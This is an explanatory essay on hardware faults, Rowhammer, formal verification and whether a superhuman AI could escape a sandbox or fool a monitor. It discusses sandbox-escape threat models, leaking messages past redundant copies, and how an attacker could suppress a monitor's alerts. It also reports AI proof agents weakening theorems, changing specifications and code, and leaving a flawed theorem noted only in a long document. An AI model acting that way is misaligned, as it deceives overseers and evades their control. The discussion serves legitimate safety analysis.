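The ATSB never identified what triggered the bad data. It judged most explanations unlikely but couldn't determine whether a high-energy particle had hit a chip. The processor module in the faulty unit lacked the error correction that newer modules had. When another Qantas A330 had the same problem that December, its pilots followed a new procedure and switched off the faulty unit within 28 seconds.

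### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 briefly pitched down while flying from Cancún to Newark. It lost only about 100 feet, but AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports minor injuries to 18 passengers and four cabin crew. According to AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025), technicians found that one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control its pitch and roll, had malfunctioned.

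On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. In an emergency directive, EASA (2025) required airlines to replace or modify the L104 version of the ELAC. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that around 6,000 aircraft were affected. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* later reported that fewer than 100 still needed the change. EASA (2026) says that, in the worst case, an uncommanded movement could have overstressed the aircraft's structure.

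Other parts of the system contained the fault on the JetBlue flight. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA. The dive probably happened during a switchover between ELACs, according to the same notice. If so, the spare computer limited the harm but didn't prevent it. Safety depended on the system stopping a corrupted value before it moved the elevators, which the system failed to do.

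The evidence for radiation is indirect. In *Single Event Upset*, the Belgian solar data centre SIDC judges that a single high-energy particle most likely flipped a bit. Passengers suing the companies point out that the French notice mentions only the switchover, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. The notice was preliminary, so its omission of radiation is weak evidence against Airbus's explanation.

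In the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*, safety engineers also wondered how a software change could fix random bit flips. One suggested that the new software might be more sensitive to them than the old. This is conjecture, but it is plausible, because a corrupted value stays in use longer in a program that stores it for several minutes than in one that recalculates it every few milliseconds.

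### When somebody chooses the faults

An attacker can arrange coincidences that would almost never happen by chance. In the eight-bit code above, suppose positions 3, 5 and 6 flip. Each of the three groups contains two of these positions, so all the groups still look correct. Only the total is odd, so the controller treats the eighth bit as the error, flips it, and accepts data with three wrong bits.

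The larger codes in servers have similar weaknesses, but random errors rarely expose them. A 16-gigabyte memory contains about 2 billion 64-bit words. If bit flips landed at random, the chance that the next two would hit the same word as the first would be less than one in a billion billion.

In 2019 Lucian Cojocar, Kaveh Razavi and colleagues in Amsterdam showed in *Exploiting Correcting Codes* that Rowhammer, which flips bits by reading memory repeatedly, could get past error correction on real servers. The attack took much more work than ordinary Rowhammer. Manufacturers kept their error-correcting codes secret, so the researchers worked them out by causing errors on test machines, sometimes with syringe needles on the memory's contacts. They also had to find three bits in one word that they could flip together, without first causing a double error that might crash the machine.

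A timing side channel made this possible. Error correction hid each flip from ordinary programs, but correcting an error takes measurably longer than an ordinary read, so the researchers could time reads to find usable bits one at a time. The attack took between about half an hour and a week on an older generation of memory, and the attacker had to be able to run a program on the server. Error correction still slowed attackers down, and a sudden run of corrected errors could have warned an administrator. In 2026, the GPUThor attack also got past the error correction on Nvidia's graphics cards.

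Voting has the same weakness. Three identical computers offer almost no protection from a malicious input, because an exploit that works on one will probably work on all of them. Using different programs is better, but the cost of finding a flaw in each only adds up, whereas the probabilities of independent random faults multiply. If two programs each fail at random once in 100 times, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. If an attacker spends $1,300 to find a flaw in each program, finding both costs about $2,600. The attacker must also trigger both flaws at once and get the same wrong answer from each program, which may be much harder than finding the flaws.

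Extra copies can make a secret less safe. A voter that discards wrong answers can't undo a leak through power use or timing. If each of three computers independently keeps a secret with probability 0.99, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. The same applies when an AI is trying to send a message out of a sandbox, because only one of the copies has to leak it.

Stopping safely is more useful against an attacker. The operator of an AI sandbox can usually shut it down when two different monitors disagree, much as the Swedish railway turned its signals red. An attacker whose exploit works only one time in ten would probably cause a shutdown before succeeding, and the operator could investigate before allowing another attempt. But anyone who can cause a disagreement can also stop the system. That is acceptable for most sandboxes, but this approach would not have worked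 for Ariane 5, which had no safe way to stop.

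## Can mathematical proof rule unspecified behaviour out?

Testing covers only some of the situations a program might face, and extra copies help only if they don't share a mistake. A mathematical proof can cover every situation, including inputs an attacker would choose. Researchers have proved operating system kernels and compilers correct, and AI has recently greatly reduced the effort such proofs take. But a proof applies to a description of a machine, and the real machine may do things the description leaves out.

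### How a finite proof covers endless runs

In Dullien's linked-list server, which stores passwords and secrets, every block of data begins at a memory cell whose number is a multiple of three. To prove that the server always keeps this rule, somebody has to show two things:

1. When the server starts, every link points to a multiple of three.
2. If every link points to a multiple of three before an operation, the same is true afterwards.

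The rule is then an invariant, meaning that it holds whatever users send and however long the server runs. A full correctness proof combines many invariants to show that the specification allows everything the program can visibly do.

The second step covers only the operations that the environment model includes. Dullien's attacker flipped a bit that changed a link from 6 to 7. A bit flip isn't one of the server's operations, so the proof would still be valid even if the server leaked the secret. A proof can cover bit flips if its model includes them, as Dullien's proof for the flat-array version does.

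For larger programs, people write proofs in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq). A small program inside the assistant checks every step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a small operating system kernel that researchers in Australia proved correct in 2009. It does only the jobs that need full control of the machine, such as deciding which memory each program may use. File systems and most device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. The original proof covered 8,700 lines of C and took about 165,000 lines of Isabelle, according to Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*. The Linux kernel is thousands of times larger.

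The main theorem about seL4 is that its C code does what the specification describes "and nothing more", as its developers put it. This rules out undefined behaviour and out-of-bounds array writes. In some configurations, a further proof connects the C code to the compiled machine code, so a compiler could not remove a safety check undetected. Other proofs show that programs can't change or read each other's data without permission. The version for multicore processors has no such proof.

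All this depends on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out unusually clearly:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor) are correct on ARM chips.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in the right starting state.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, including the one that stores recent address translations.
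- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor don't overwrite the kernel.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak. Only the proof about keeping secrets needs this assumption.

The developers know the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing, which isolated programs might use to communicate. They had to add a defence for vulnerable Intel chips after the discovery of Meltdown, an attack that uses speculative execution to read private memory. They also warn that their predictions don't apply if a cosmic ray changes the memory.

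Within its assumptions, the proof has held up well. In more than 15 years of use, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code, now about 10,000 lines. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code. These are the developers' own figures, but the code is public and outsiders have had plenty of time to prove them wrong.

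seL4 enforces only the permissions that a system's designers choose. If they let an AI agent use an email program, the kernel will correctly let it send email. In the 2026 summit abstracts from seL4 (2026), the keynote speaker Anjana Rajan makes the broader point that every component can behave exactly as proved while the whole system remains unpredictable.

### Where verified software fails

Two teams have looked hard for bugs in verified software. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The team compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. The programs avoided undefined behaviour, so the results should have matched, and a compiler whose result differed from the majority was probably wrong.

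"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes a three-year project that reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. No two unrelated compilers gave the same wrong answer to a test, as some student programs had in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Every compiler produced wrong code at least once, including CompCert, which comes with a proof that the compiled program behaves like the C source.

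Six of CompCert's bugs were in an unverified early stage of the compiler. One made CompCert treat −1 as a huge positive number in a comparison, so −1 counted as greater than 1. Two other bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor used in the proof. The model omitted the size limit on a number inside one instruction, so CompCert could generate an instruction that the processor doesn't have. The assembler, a separate program, rejected it.

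CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the early stage. Yang and colleagues tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no more wrong code. They never found a bug in CompCert's optimiser, which the proof covered, although they found optimiser bugs in all the other compilers. Csmith didn't test some parts of C, such as strings and decimal fractions, so the evidence is very strong but covers only part of the language.

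Verified distributed systems fail in much the same places. In these systems, several computers keep copies of the same data so that the service can survive a crash. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three of them and found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 |
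| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications and tests of them | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

They searched specifically for bugs in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right, and spent more than eight months on this.

One system separated commands with line breaks but didn't check for them in user data, so a user could hide a second command inside the first. Another bug crashed a server when a replica had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The code that failed came from a verified program, but the proof did not cover how much memory the program would need. Some bugs in the verification tools could make them accept incorrect programs.

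The clearest specification bug was in the IronFleet system. Its code carried out each request only once, even if the network delivered it twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this, and that their definition of correctness didn't include the protection.

In both studies, most of the bugs were where the proved part met something people had only assumed. This helps defenders because the connecting code in the distributed systems was only a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit for it that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. But these systems were research prototypes, and the search didn't cover the operating system or the hardware, where an attacker could also look.

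### Proving more of the machine

Researchers can turn some assumptions into theorems by extending a proof to lower layers of the system. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) does this for xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code. It combines RISC-V's official formal model of the processor with models of the memory and devices. The proof covers the boot code, the assembly code, address translation, devices that write directly to memory, and power failures at any moment. It applies to the compiled kernel, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct.

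The work revealed 11 bugs in xv6. One arose because the developers had tested the system only on an emulator, which started in a different mode from the one in the RISC-V specification. xv6 depended on that mode and would have failed on a chip that followed the specification. The work also revealed a bug in the official processor model, which could restore access to a page of memory after another core had removed it. The proof doesn't yet cover whether one program can obtain another's secret data.

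A proof can also show that a processor's circuits implement its instruction set. Intel invested heavily in such methods after a division error in its Pentium chip led to an expensive recall in 1994. In 2021 Andres Erbsen and colleagues at MIT combined proofs of a program, a compiler and a simple processor into one theorem about a computer that controlled a light bulb over a network. The theorem describes only the signals entering and leaving the computer.

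This reduced the trusted computing base, the hardware, software and tools that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. The compiler proof and the processor proof could not have been combined if they had used different definitions of an instruction, so the final guarantee doesn't depend on anyone having written down the instruction set correctly.

### Contracts about timing

Hardware contracts add to the instruction set a statement of what a program's timing may reveal. In the version that Marco Guarnieri and colleagues published in 2021, C(p, s) is everything the contract warns may leak when program p starts in state s, such as which memory addresses it uses. H(p, s) is what an attacker can observe of the hardware, such as the contents of the cache. A processor satisfies the contract if, for every program p and all starting states s and s′,

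if C(p, s) = C(p, s′), then H(p, s) = H(p, s′).

The programmer has to prove that changing only the secret never changes C, so the secret can't affect H either. A password checker that stops at the first wrong letter would fail this test, because it reads more of the password when the first letter is right. A checker that always compares every letter could pass.

On a processor that uses speculative execution, the contract must also cover steps that the processor later discards. Researchers have proved that a few small open-source RISC-V processors satisfy such contracts. Intel and AMD keep their designs secret, so outsiders can only test their chips, by running a program twice with different data and comparing the traces it leaves. These tests have found violations. A proof would give stronger assurance, but it would hold only against an attacker who can observe nothing beyond what H includes.

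### Memory protection in hardware

CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, limits what a program can do after something goes wrong. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is just a number. A CHERI pointer also contains the range of addresses it may reach, and the hardware keeps a hidden tag that marks it as genuine. A program can narrow the range but not widen it. If the program overwrites the pointer with ordinary data, the hardware clears the tag and the pointer stops working.

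In 2022 researchers proved that the instruction set of Morello, Arm's experimental CHERI processor, prevents a program from giving itself more access than it already has. The proof covers the specification of the instructions but not the circuits.

CHERI might have stopped the attack on Dullien's linked-list server if each block had its own CHERI pointer, limited to that block's three cells. After the flip from 6 to 7, the server could still read cells 7 and 8, but the hardware would block the write to cell 9, which holds the defender's password. However, a different flip might change the range stored in the pointer, and the pointer's tag would still mark it as genuine because no instruction had written to the pointer.

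Proofs about processors usually apply only to a digital description, in which every signal is 0 or 1 and changes at the ticks of a clock. This description leaves out the physical effects behind Rowhammer, voltage attacks and radio leaks. It also describes the design, not the individual chip, so the proof can't rule out manufacturing defects like those that Google and Meta found in their processors.

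### The proposal for provably safe AI

Max Tegmark of MIT and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want to use proofs to control AI systems that are more capable than people. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they argue that this is the only approach that guarantees control. Roughly, it would work like this:

1. People specify what the AI must and must not do.
2. AI tools extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to reason about.
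3. AI tools write a proof that the code meets the specification.
4. A simple program checks the proof, and secure hardware runs the code only if the proof is valid.

The proposal relies on two facts. A proof can be very hard to find but easy to check, and no AI can find a valid proof of a false statement. The hardware could enforce other rules, such as shutting an AI down unless somebody regularly renews its permission to run. Sensors would detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys.

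The second step may be the hardest, because nobody knows whether ordinary code can capture what a large language model has learned and still be simple enough to verify. Even if it can, a physical attack such as Rowhammer could defeat hardware whose digital design is provably correct.

Omohundro accepts this. In an online discussion in 2024, he wrote that chip companies had concentrated on digital circuits and that there were many other physical ways to attack a chip. He suggested formally modelling the memory chip's materials and electromagnetic behaviour. Engineers could use the model to identify every dangerous pattern of reads, then translate software into equivalent versions that provably avoid those patterns. He admitted that this would not be easy.

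Protection against Rowhammer may not require such a detailed model. Engineers could assume that no bit flips if programs open the neighbouring rows fewer than, say, 1,000 times between refreshes, and then prove that the memory controller enforces this limit. They could test the assumption and leave a wide safety margin. But bits flip after far fewer openings in newer memory than in older memory, so engineers would have to test each new design.

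Effects that nobody has identified are much harder to protect against. Before researchers described Rowhammer, few people would have thought to include such a limit in a proof. A detailed enough physical model might have predicted the effect, since it involved no new physics. But a memory chip has billions of capacitors that all differ slightly, and no one can calculate the behaviour of every atom, so any practical model would leave a model gap.

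### How AI has changed the cost

Proofs used to require so much expert work that few organisations attempted them. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. Donaldson reports that updating the proof after one feature was added took about one more person-year. In 2024, GPT-4 could prove only 20% of a set of theorems from seL4, although nearly 40% of the set needed only a one-line proof.

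Progress since then has been very fast. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports a system that proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in another seL4 benchmark. For *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the proofs from the four core modules of Iris, a widely used framework for reasoning about programs that share memory. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote new proofs of all 4,257 theorems, and 79% of its first attempts succeeded. The work took about 380 hours of model time, or a little over five minutes per theorem. Most earlier AI systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in easier collections.

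The xv6 project is a better guide to the work needed to verify a complete system, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich began without a finished plan or a suitable framework. They completed the proof in 102 days with AI agents, which wrote nearly 1.3 million lines. Whenever the researchers changed the kernel, an agent could repair the proofs within several hours. Costs may well fall further. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes a system that chooses which parts of a proof to work on next, and reports costs up to 30.9% below those of the strongest alternative.

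In *Cyber Defence*, Metz describes several startups that want to verify ordinary software with Lean, the proof assistant behind many of AI's recent results in mathematics. According to the abstracts from seL4, the drafters of a European security standard for operating systems have accepted formal verification as a way to reduce certain risks.

### What cheaper proofs don't supply

In the Iris experiment, people had already written the theorems and the agents only had to prove them. Even then, Kan and colleagues had to guard against cheating, because an agent that can edit a file freely can satisfy the proof checker by deleting a difficult theorem or replacing it with a weaker one. They did so by checking that each original statement was still there, which works only if the original statements are right.

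The agents working on xv6 also sometimes changed a specification to make its proof easier, and one altered the kernel's code and added an assumption to get around a bug it had not recognised. At one stage, a proof was meant to show that the file system survived crashes, but its theorem assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every reboot. The theorem was true and the proof checker was right to accept it, but it did not show that files would survive a crash.

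An agent had recorded this problem in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They learned about it only when they asked whether all the work was finished. They then replaced the theorem with one about the state of the disk after the crash.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich reduced the risk by proving a simple statement about the whole system: if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a few listed errors. To understand exactly what this means, a reviewer has to read about 4,600 lines of the project's definitions and 21,000 lines of the processor model, which is a lot but far less than the whole proof. The theorem would also be true of a computer that never printed anything, so the researchers had to run xv6 to confirm that it works.

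AI can help people find mistakes in a specification, for instance by trying to prove it and reporting where the proof fails. Donaldson recommends testing specifications as well as reviewing them. Neither method can supply a requirement that nobody has thought of.

The software that runs language models for users has an unusually clear specification. A model's weights and the text so far mathematically determine what the model should compute for the next token (a word or part of a word). Donaldson and his colleagues are working to verify this software in a project called Keystone. A proof could show that the software does this calculation correctly, whatever shortcuts it uses to save time. It would not show that the resulting text is true or harmless, because the specification covers only the calculation.

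## Could a superhuman AI get past any interface engineers can build?

Proofs and careful engineering protect a system only under the conditions that people have modelled. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might find conditions that nobody thought to include. Some writers on AI safety conclude that people could never be confident of confining one. In 2022 an engineer replied in an online discussion that hardware attacks need a long list of favourable conditions, and that engineers already know how to prevent those conditions.

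### Why people might not know what an AI can do

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. He gives the example of a strong chess program playing a novice. The program is uncontainable on the chessboard because the novice can't imagine everything it might do there, but it isn't uncontainable in the wider world, since the novice knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over.

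He calls a domain rich if it is too large and irregular for people to search for all the best strategies, and if its known rules don't let them put absolute limits on what a strategy could achieve. Tic-tac-toe on paper isn't rich, since even a perfect player can only draw against somebody who knows the basics. Tic-tac-toe on a real computer might be, because the computer has circuits, a power supply and people nearby. Similarly, somebody playing chess across a real table could bribe the referee or switch the pieces when nobody is looking.

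Applied to interfaces, these ideas give the following argument:

1. Physical things affect whatever is around them, so the machine behind an interface can do more than the interface describes.
2. The combinations of things it can do are too numerous and irregular for people to search.
3. A more capable AI can search more of them, and may know relevant facts that people don't.
4. People can't put a reliable limit on what that search would find, because they can't do the search themselves and don't know all the rules that apply.
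5. People should therefore not be confident that the AI has no way past the interface.

Yudkowsky uses air conditioning to illustrate the part about unknown facts. Someone in the 11th century could understand cooling a house with river water but, if shown a drawing of an air conditioner, would see no reason to expect the machine to work.

*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, a 2025 forum post, supports the third premise with examples of people. Trevor Rainbolt can sometimes identify a country from a photograph of its pavement, and Joaquín Guzmán remained a major drug trafficker while in prison. Commenters replied that Rainbolt has practised a great deal and his videos show his best guesses, and that Guzmán had associates who brought him cash to bribe the guards. The examples show that people misjudge what others can do, but practice and outside help explain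 much of what the two men achieved, and a confined AI may have neither.

### How strong is the conclusion?

Yudkowsky's own claim is fairly modest. He says people should give any superintelligence at least a one-in-three probability of being cognitively uncontainable, unless its options are no more complicated than those of a "Zermelo-Fraenkel provability Oracle". Such an Oracle is a hypothetical AI that only reports whether a mathematical statement can be proved from the standard axioms of set theory.

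The one-in-three probability is far from certainty, and it covers only whether people can't predict the AI's options. To get past an interface, the AI would also need one of those options to work and the means to carry it out. Yudkowsky left open whether the best possible estimate of the chance that an AI is contained, in a sandbox with only very limited outputs, is closer to 20% or 80%.

The fourth premise is the weakest. People can sometimes work out limits on what a search will find without doing the search. A novice can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can be certain that a player with only a king left won't deliver checkmate. Yudkowsky allows for this, and accepts that no agent, however intelligent, could turn lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions. The proof that seL4's code does only what its specification describes also establishes a limit of this kind, as does Dullien's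 proof about the flat-array server.

But the rule about the lone king covers only the game of chess, not everything that might happen at a chess table. It is therefore plausible that a superhuman AI could get past an interface where people lack a rule they can trust about the real machine. Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly reading memory, was such a case before anyone had described it. The combined behaviour of a modern processor, its memory and a few million lines of software is much less well understood than chemistry.

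### Attacks that cross layers

The AI safety writer Thane Ruthenis argues that anyone who looks at only one layer of a system will miss some attacks. His example is a reported attack in which software changes the speed of a computer's hard drive and a nearby microphone picks up the sound. Neither the software's odd use of the drive nor the presence of a microphone reveals the leak unless someone considers them together.

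*On Seeing Through and Unseeing* similarly describes the hacker's way of thinking as ignoring a system's abstractions and treating it as a collection of parts to build something else from. Rowhammer fits this description well. It can be used to take over a computer, though a programmer would see only a program reading its own memory, and a circuit designer would see only a capacitor losing a little charge.

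Ruthenis concludes that anyone short of a superintelligence would find it close to impossible to build a "nontrivially complicated system" that is secure against a superintelligent attacker, but his example doesn't establish this. Engineers can examine several layers together, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did when they proved the xv6 operating system correct down to its processor and devices. Defenders can also sometimes stop an attack without recognising it. For example, keeping microphones out of a room blocks every signal that depends on one, including signals nobody has thought of.

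Still, examining layers together becomes much harder as systems grow, and Linux has thousands of times as much code as xv6. So Ruthenis's claim is much more plausible for a system like Linux than for a small device with one job.

### The safety engineer's case

The 2022 reply came from a commenter called anonymousaisafety, who described a career in hardware and software systems. Somebody had suggested that making computers secure against hardware attacks such as Rowhammer might take superhuman AI. The commenter answered that engineers could already build systems that nobody could effectively hack, and that many hardware attacks exist mainly to lengthen researchers' publication lists.

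According to the commenter, Rowhammer works only if the attacker has everything in the first column of this table. The other columns compare an AI agent that runs its own programs on an ordinary server with a small controller whose code never changes:

| What the attacker needs | AI agent on an ordinary server | Fixed controller |
|---|---|---|
| The exact hardware and software | Can often ask the operating system | Might know them from documents |
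| The location of a useful bit | Can experiment to find one | Can't experiment |
| A target that runs the attacker's code | Yes | No |
| Uninterrupted time, from minutes to days | Often | No |
| Memory that the system doesn't check and repair quickly | Often | Less likely, because a small memory takes little time to check |
| No separate computers that vote on results | Usually | Depends on the design |
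| A target that doesn't crash during the attack | Uncertain | Uncertain |

If the memory has error correction, the attacker must also know which code it uses.

The commenter's ideal system keeps its program in read-only memory and can't run anything else. Network equipment in front of it discards unexpected messages and limits the rate of the rest. Legitimate messages have a fixed format, and only senders with a secret key can produce them. The rate limit would also stop Rowhammer attacks that work over a network, because they need a flood of messages.

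In this view, security analysis begins by asking what the attacker can control. If the attacker controls nothing, its intelligence doesn't matter. This is a reply to the second and third premises above, because better search is useless to an AI that can't act on what it finds.

However, the commenter is as pessimistic as Ruthenis about systems that run outside code. The commenter writes that sandboxes and user permissions are futile because somebody will eventually find another side channel, so engineers shouldn't run untrusted code at all. Engineers can easily follow that advice when they build a thermostat, but not when they build an AI coding agent, because its job is to write and run programs.

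An AI that only produces text has some control over the processor, but much less than it would have by running its own program. The developer's software determines which instructions the processor runs, and the AI mainly influences the numbers those instructions work on. Those numbers can still affect which parts of a neural network run, as the GATEBLEED attack on AI accelerators showed.

### What has changed since 2022

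The commenter wrote that nobody had used Rowhammer in a real attack in the eight years since its discovery. That still seems true. Sims reported no real attack in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, which covered research on graphics cards in 2026. Heckel and colleagues supported some of the commenter's criticism in their review of 32 papers on Rowhammer attacks, finding that researchers had overestimated what attackers can do, used unrealistic scenarios and tested too few memory modules.

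Several of the listed conditions are now easier to meet:

- An attack can be quick. In the tests that Heckel and colleagues ran on volunteers' computers, the average time to the first flipped bit ranged from almost nothing to 115 minutes, depending on the tool. The longest wait was 617 minutes. The *Phoenix* attack could take over a whole computer in less than two minutes.
- Error correction is a weaker obstacle. Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ECC.fail*, mounted Rowhammer attacks on DDR4 servers that had it, and GPUThor later defeated it on graphics cards.
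- Attackers need less expertise, because software can automate the whole process. Heckel and colleagues consider the success rate of their automatic tests high enough to interest real attackers, and think better methods might raise it to between 20% and 40%.

The success rate of those tests may overstate what an ordinary program could do. All the tools that worked well on DDR4 needed memory in unusually large blocks, which Heckel and colleagues had set up in advance. On most people's computers, a program needs special privileges to get blocks that large.

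The lack of real attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks. As the commenter pointed out, criminals can leave infected USB sticks lying around or persuade people to download malware, so they have little reason to attack memory chips. If an AI sandbox blocked the easy routes, a difficult hardware attack might become the best one available. The attackers who used undocumented registers in iPhones went to that trouble for a valuable target.

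Published research has the opposite bias. Another participant in these debates noted that researchers earn no money or attention for an attack that fails, and journalists have no story. Readers therefore seldom hear about the machines that withstood an attack.

### Faults that aren't random

One reply to arguments from safety engineering is that the field's calculations assume faults are random and mostly independent. For example, engineers can detect accidental changes to a file with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents. If a few bits change by accident, the checksum almost certainly won't match. But somebody who changes the file deliberately can calculate a new checksum to go with it. To detect deliberate changes, engineers need a digital signature, which nobody can produce without a secret key.

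Voting between identical computers also fails against a malicious input, but the commenter's narrower claim that Rowhammer can't defeat three voting computers is easier to defend. Fei (2026), in *ROBBIN*, notes that the bits an attacker can usefully flip differ between memory devices. To outvote the third computer, an attacker would have to find matching weaknesses in two different devices and exploit them at the same time. So voting can still help against an intelligent attacker when the weakness is specific to each device rather than part of their shared design.

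### What a surprise reveals

Yudkowsky mentions that the developers of OpenBSD, an unusually security-focused operating system, treat every crash as a security problem. The system isn't supposed to crash, so a crash shows that they have misunderstood something, and they may have misunderstood its security too.

Another forum user replied that this degree of caution is needed mainly for operating systems and programs in C, where one corrupted memory address can let an attacker corrupt others until the attacker controls the whole program. In most other software, a crash usually doesn't give an attacker any control.

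The forum user compared this spread to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each corrupted value lets an attacker corrupt r more on average. If r is below 1, the expected total, including the first, is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r).

For r = 0.5 the total is 2, and for r = 0.9 it is 10. If r is 1 or more, the formula sets no limit on the corruption, which can spread through all the memory the program can reach. Some defences, such as memory-safe languages, are meant to prevent the first corruption, while others, such as sandboxes, are meant to reduce r. Dullien's flat array has a very low r because it contains no links. But a deliberate attacker will choose the most useful value to corrupt, so a low average r is less reassuring against an attacker than against random faults.

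This explains why some surprises are much more dangerous than others, but it doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky. As a third user objected, if a safety-critical system does something its engineers thought impossible, they have misunderstood it, whatever language they used. For example, Airbus engineers wrongly assumed that the A330 could cope with any fault in a single data unit, and the failure that exposed their mistake involved no memory corruption.

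The second user also thought security was improving, judging by the market price of a working attack, but that measure now looks less encouraging. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that the Pwn2Own hacking contest has historically paid $20,000 for a Linux kernel exploit of the kind that OpenAI's agents produced for about $1,280. The difference is large, although a prize isn't the same as a production cost.

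### Inputs that a system can't refuse

In the 2022 discussion, another participant asked which tasks a computer could perform without being hackable by a superhuman attacker. Tic-tac-toe seemed possible to the participant, who was more doubtful about a monitor that looks for dangerous AI activity in network traffic. Its purpose is to find unexpected messages, so it can't discard them.

The engineer responded with a design that assumes an attacker may take over part of the monitor:

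1. A group of computers reads the traffic. These are the only machines that handle whatever an attacker sends.
2. Each has a small separate device that can send one kind of alert in a fixed format. Taking over the computer lets an attacker change the contents of an alert, but not send any other kind of message.
3. A central computer, with no connection to the wider network, receives only these alerts. Engineers test it with every type of alert that the devices can produce.
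4. Each reading computer also sends a regular signal, perhaps 100 times a second, so the central computer can tell if it has crashed.
5. A person reviews an alert before anyone acts on it.

An attacker could still take over a reading computer and suppress its alerts while keeping the regular signal going. The engineer admitted this, but said the monitor would fail in the same way if it didn't recognise dangerous activity, which might be much more likely.

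The other participant then raised the problem of updates. If the engineers never update the monitor, they have to get a very difficult task right the first time, and the monitor has to keep working as AI changes. If they do update it, an attacker can target the people and computers that produce the updates. Neither participant had a solution, and this seems to be the hardest problem for anyone who wants to protect a complicated system by keeping it fixed.

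The design doesn't make the complicated part secure, but it limits what an attacker gains by taking that part over. An AI sandbox could use the same idea. The AI needs powerful general-purpose computers, but its messages could pass through a small fixed device that accepts only a few formats. An attack on the device would then have to use messages in those formats.

A system that has to accept messages from strangers can still refuse many of them. Hackaday describes a serious Linux flaw that an attacker can trigger over a network without logging in. The flaw involves an optional feature of internet messages that almost no legitimate traffic uses, so two Linux suppliers published firewall rules that discard every message using that feature. An administrator could have set such a rule years earlier without knowing about the flaw.

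### Information leaking out and information leaking in

The forum post *Side-channels: input versus output* separates signals that leak out of a computation from knowledge of the world that leaks in, which people on both sides of this debate often treat as alike. It accepts that outward leaks are very hard to stop, because somebody outside can measure them with any instrument that physics allows.

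An AI inside the computation has no such instruments. Suppose a program is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same steps. Let x be its input and w everything else about the world, including the temperature of the room and the people in the building. If the computer runs the program correctly, its internal state after n steps is

sₙ = Fₙ(x).

The world w doesn't appear in the formula, so nothing inside the program can depend on it except through x. However intelligent the AI is, it can't infer a fact that makes no difference to anything it receives.

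From this, *Side-channels* concludes that developers could prevent an AI built for one task from learning particular facts about, say, human psychology or viruses if they met two conditions. First, the training data must be just as likely in a very different universe, such as one where octopus-like beings had built the AI. Games that a Go program plays against itself are an example of such data. Second, the sandbox must be deterministic, with no clock, network connection or source of randomness, and with error-correcting memory. According to the post, neither condition is likely to hold by default.

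One of several objections from commenters was that the results of arithmetic can contain clues about the computer. Computers round decimal fractions, so adding a long list in eight parts can give a slightly different total from adding it in order. An AI might infer from the total how many processor cores did the work. Each detail reveals only a little, and the author thought that many of them, such as the use of binary numbers, would be common to computers anywhere. But a few details might be enough for an AI that already knows a lot about computers.

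Another objection was that random memory errors bring something in from outside. The author cited a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 faults per billion device-hours. Training GPT-3 took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours, so the expected number of faults is between 0.0002 and 0.06. However, memory isn't the only source of errors, and a large training run can contain a few, as Meta's run for Llama 3 did. The author's better answer is that an AI can learn almost nothing useful about the world from random errors.

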